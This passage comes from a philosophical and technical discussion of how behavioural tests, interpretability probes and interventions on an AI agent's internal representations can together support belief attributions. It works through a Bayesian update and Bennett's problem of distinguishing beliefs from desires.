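The two-sensor test shows how evidence from inside an agent could strengthen evidence from its actions. When the agent learns that the better sensor examined an old copy of the program and switches to the date routine, a probe should also detect that the agent's probability for the settings has fallen from about 0.86 to 0.4. The probe should find no such change after the irrelevant remark about an old manual. If the experimenter then restores the representation from before the agent learned about the old copy, the agent should choose the settings again.

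In the earlier calculation, passing a test with a reversed cue raised the probability of the belief from 0.2 to 0.53. Suppose an intervention like this would succeed with probability 0.6 if the agent had the belief and 0.1 if it did not. If this result is independent of the behavioural test, success would raise the odds from 1.125 to 6.75, and

$$P(B \mid M, I) = \frac{6.75}{7.75} \approx 0.87,$$

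where $I$ stands for the successful intervention. Failure would multiply the odds by 0.4/0.9 and lower the probability to about 0.33. The figure of 0.6 allows for the difficulty of changing a belief even when there is one.

The two results are not completely independent, since an agent that models a careful engineer might pass both tests. But an agent that passed the behavioural test by habitually following certain words would probably fail the intervention, because no single estimate of the fault's location would guide both its repair and its memo. The intervention can therefore rule out some explanations that further behavioural tests might leave open.

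Tests of action also help researchers interpret what they find inside the agent. A model's activations contain a great deal of information, and a probe can't show which parts matter. When researchers change the agent's task or discredit a sensor, they know whether a belief should change, so they can check whether a state they have found behaves like a belief.

Evidence from inside the agent could also help with Bennett's problem of telling beliefs and desires apart. When the agent in the maze moves away from the goal and towards a useless key, it may have misjudged where the goal is, or it may want the key. If its map shows the goal in the right place and interventions confirm that the map guides its moves, the agent probably hasn't misjudged the goal's position. The researchers could then test whether it wants the key or believes it needs the key to reach the goal.
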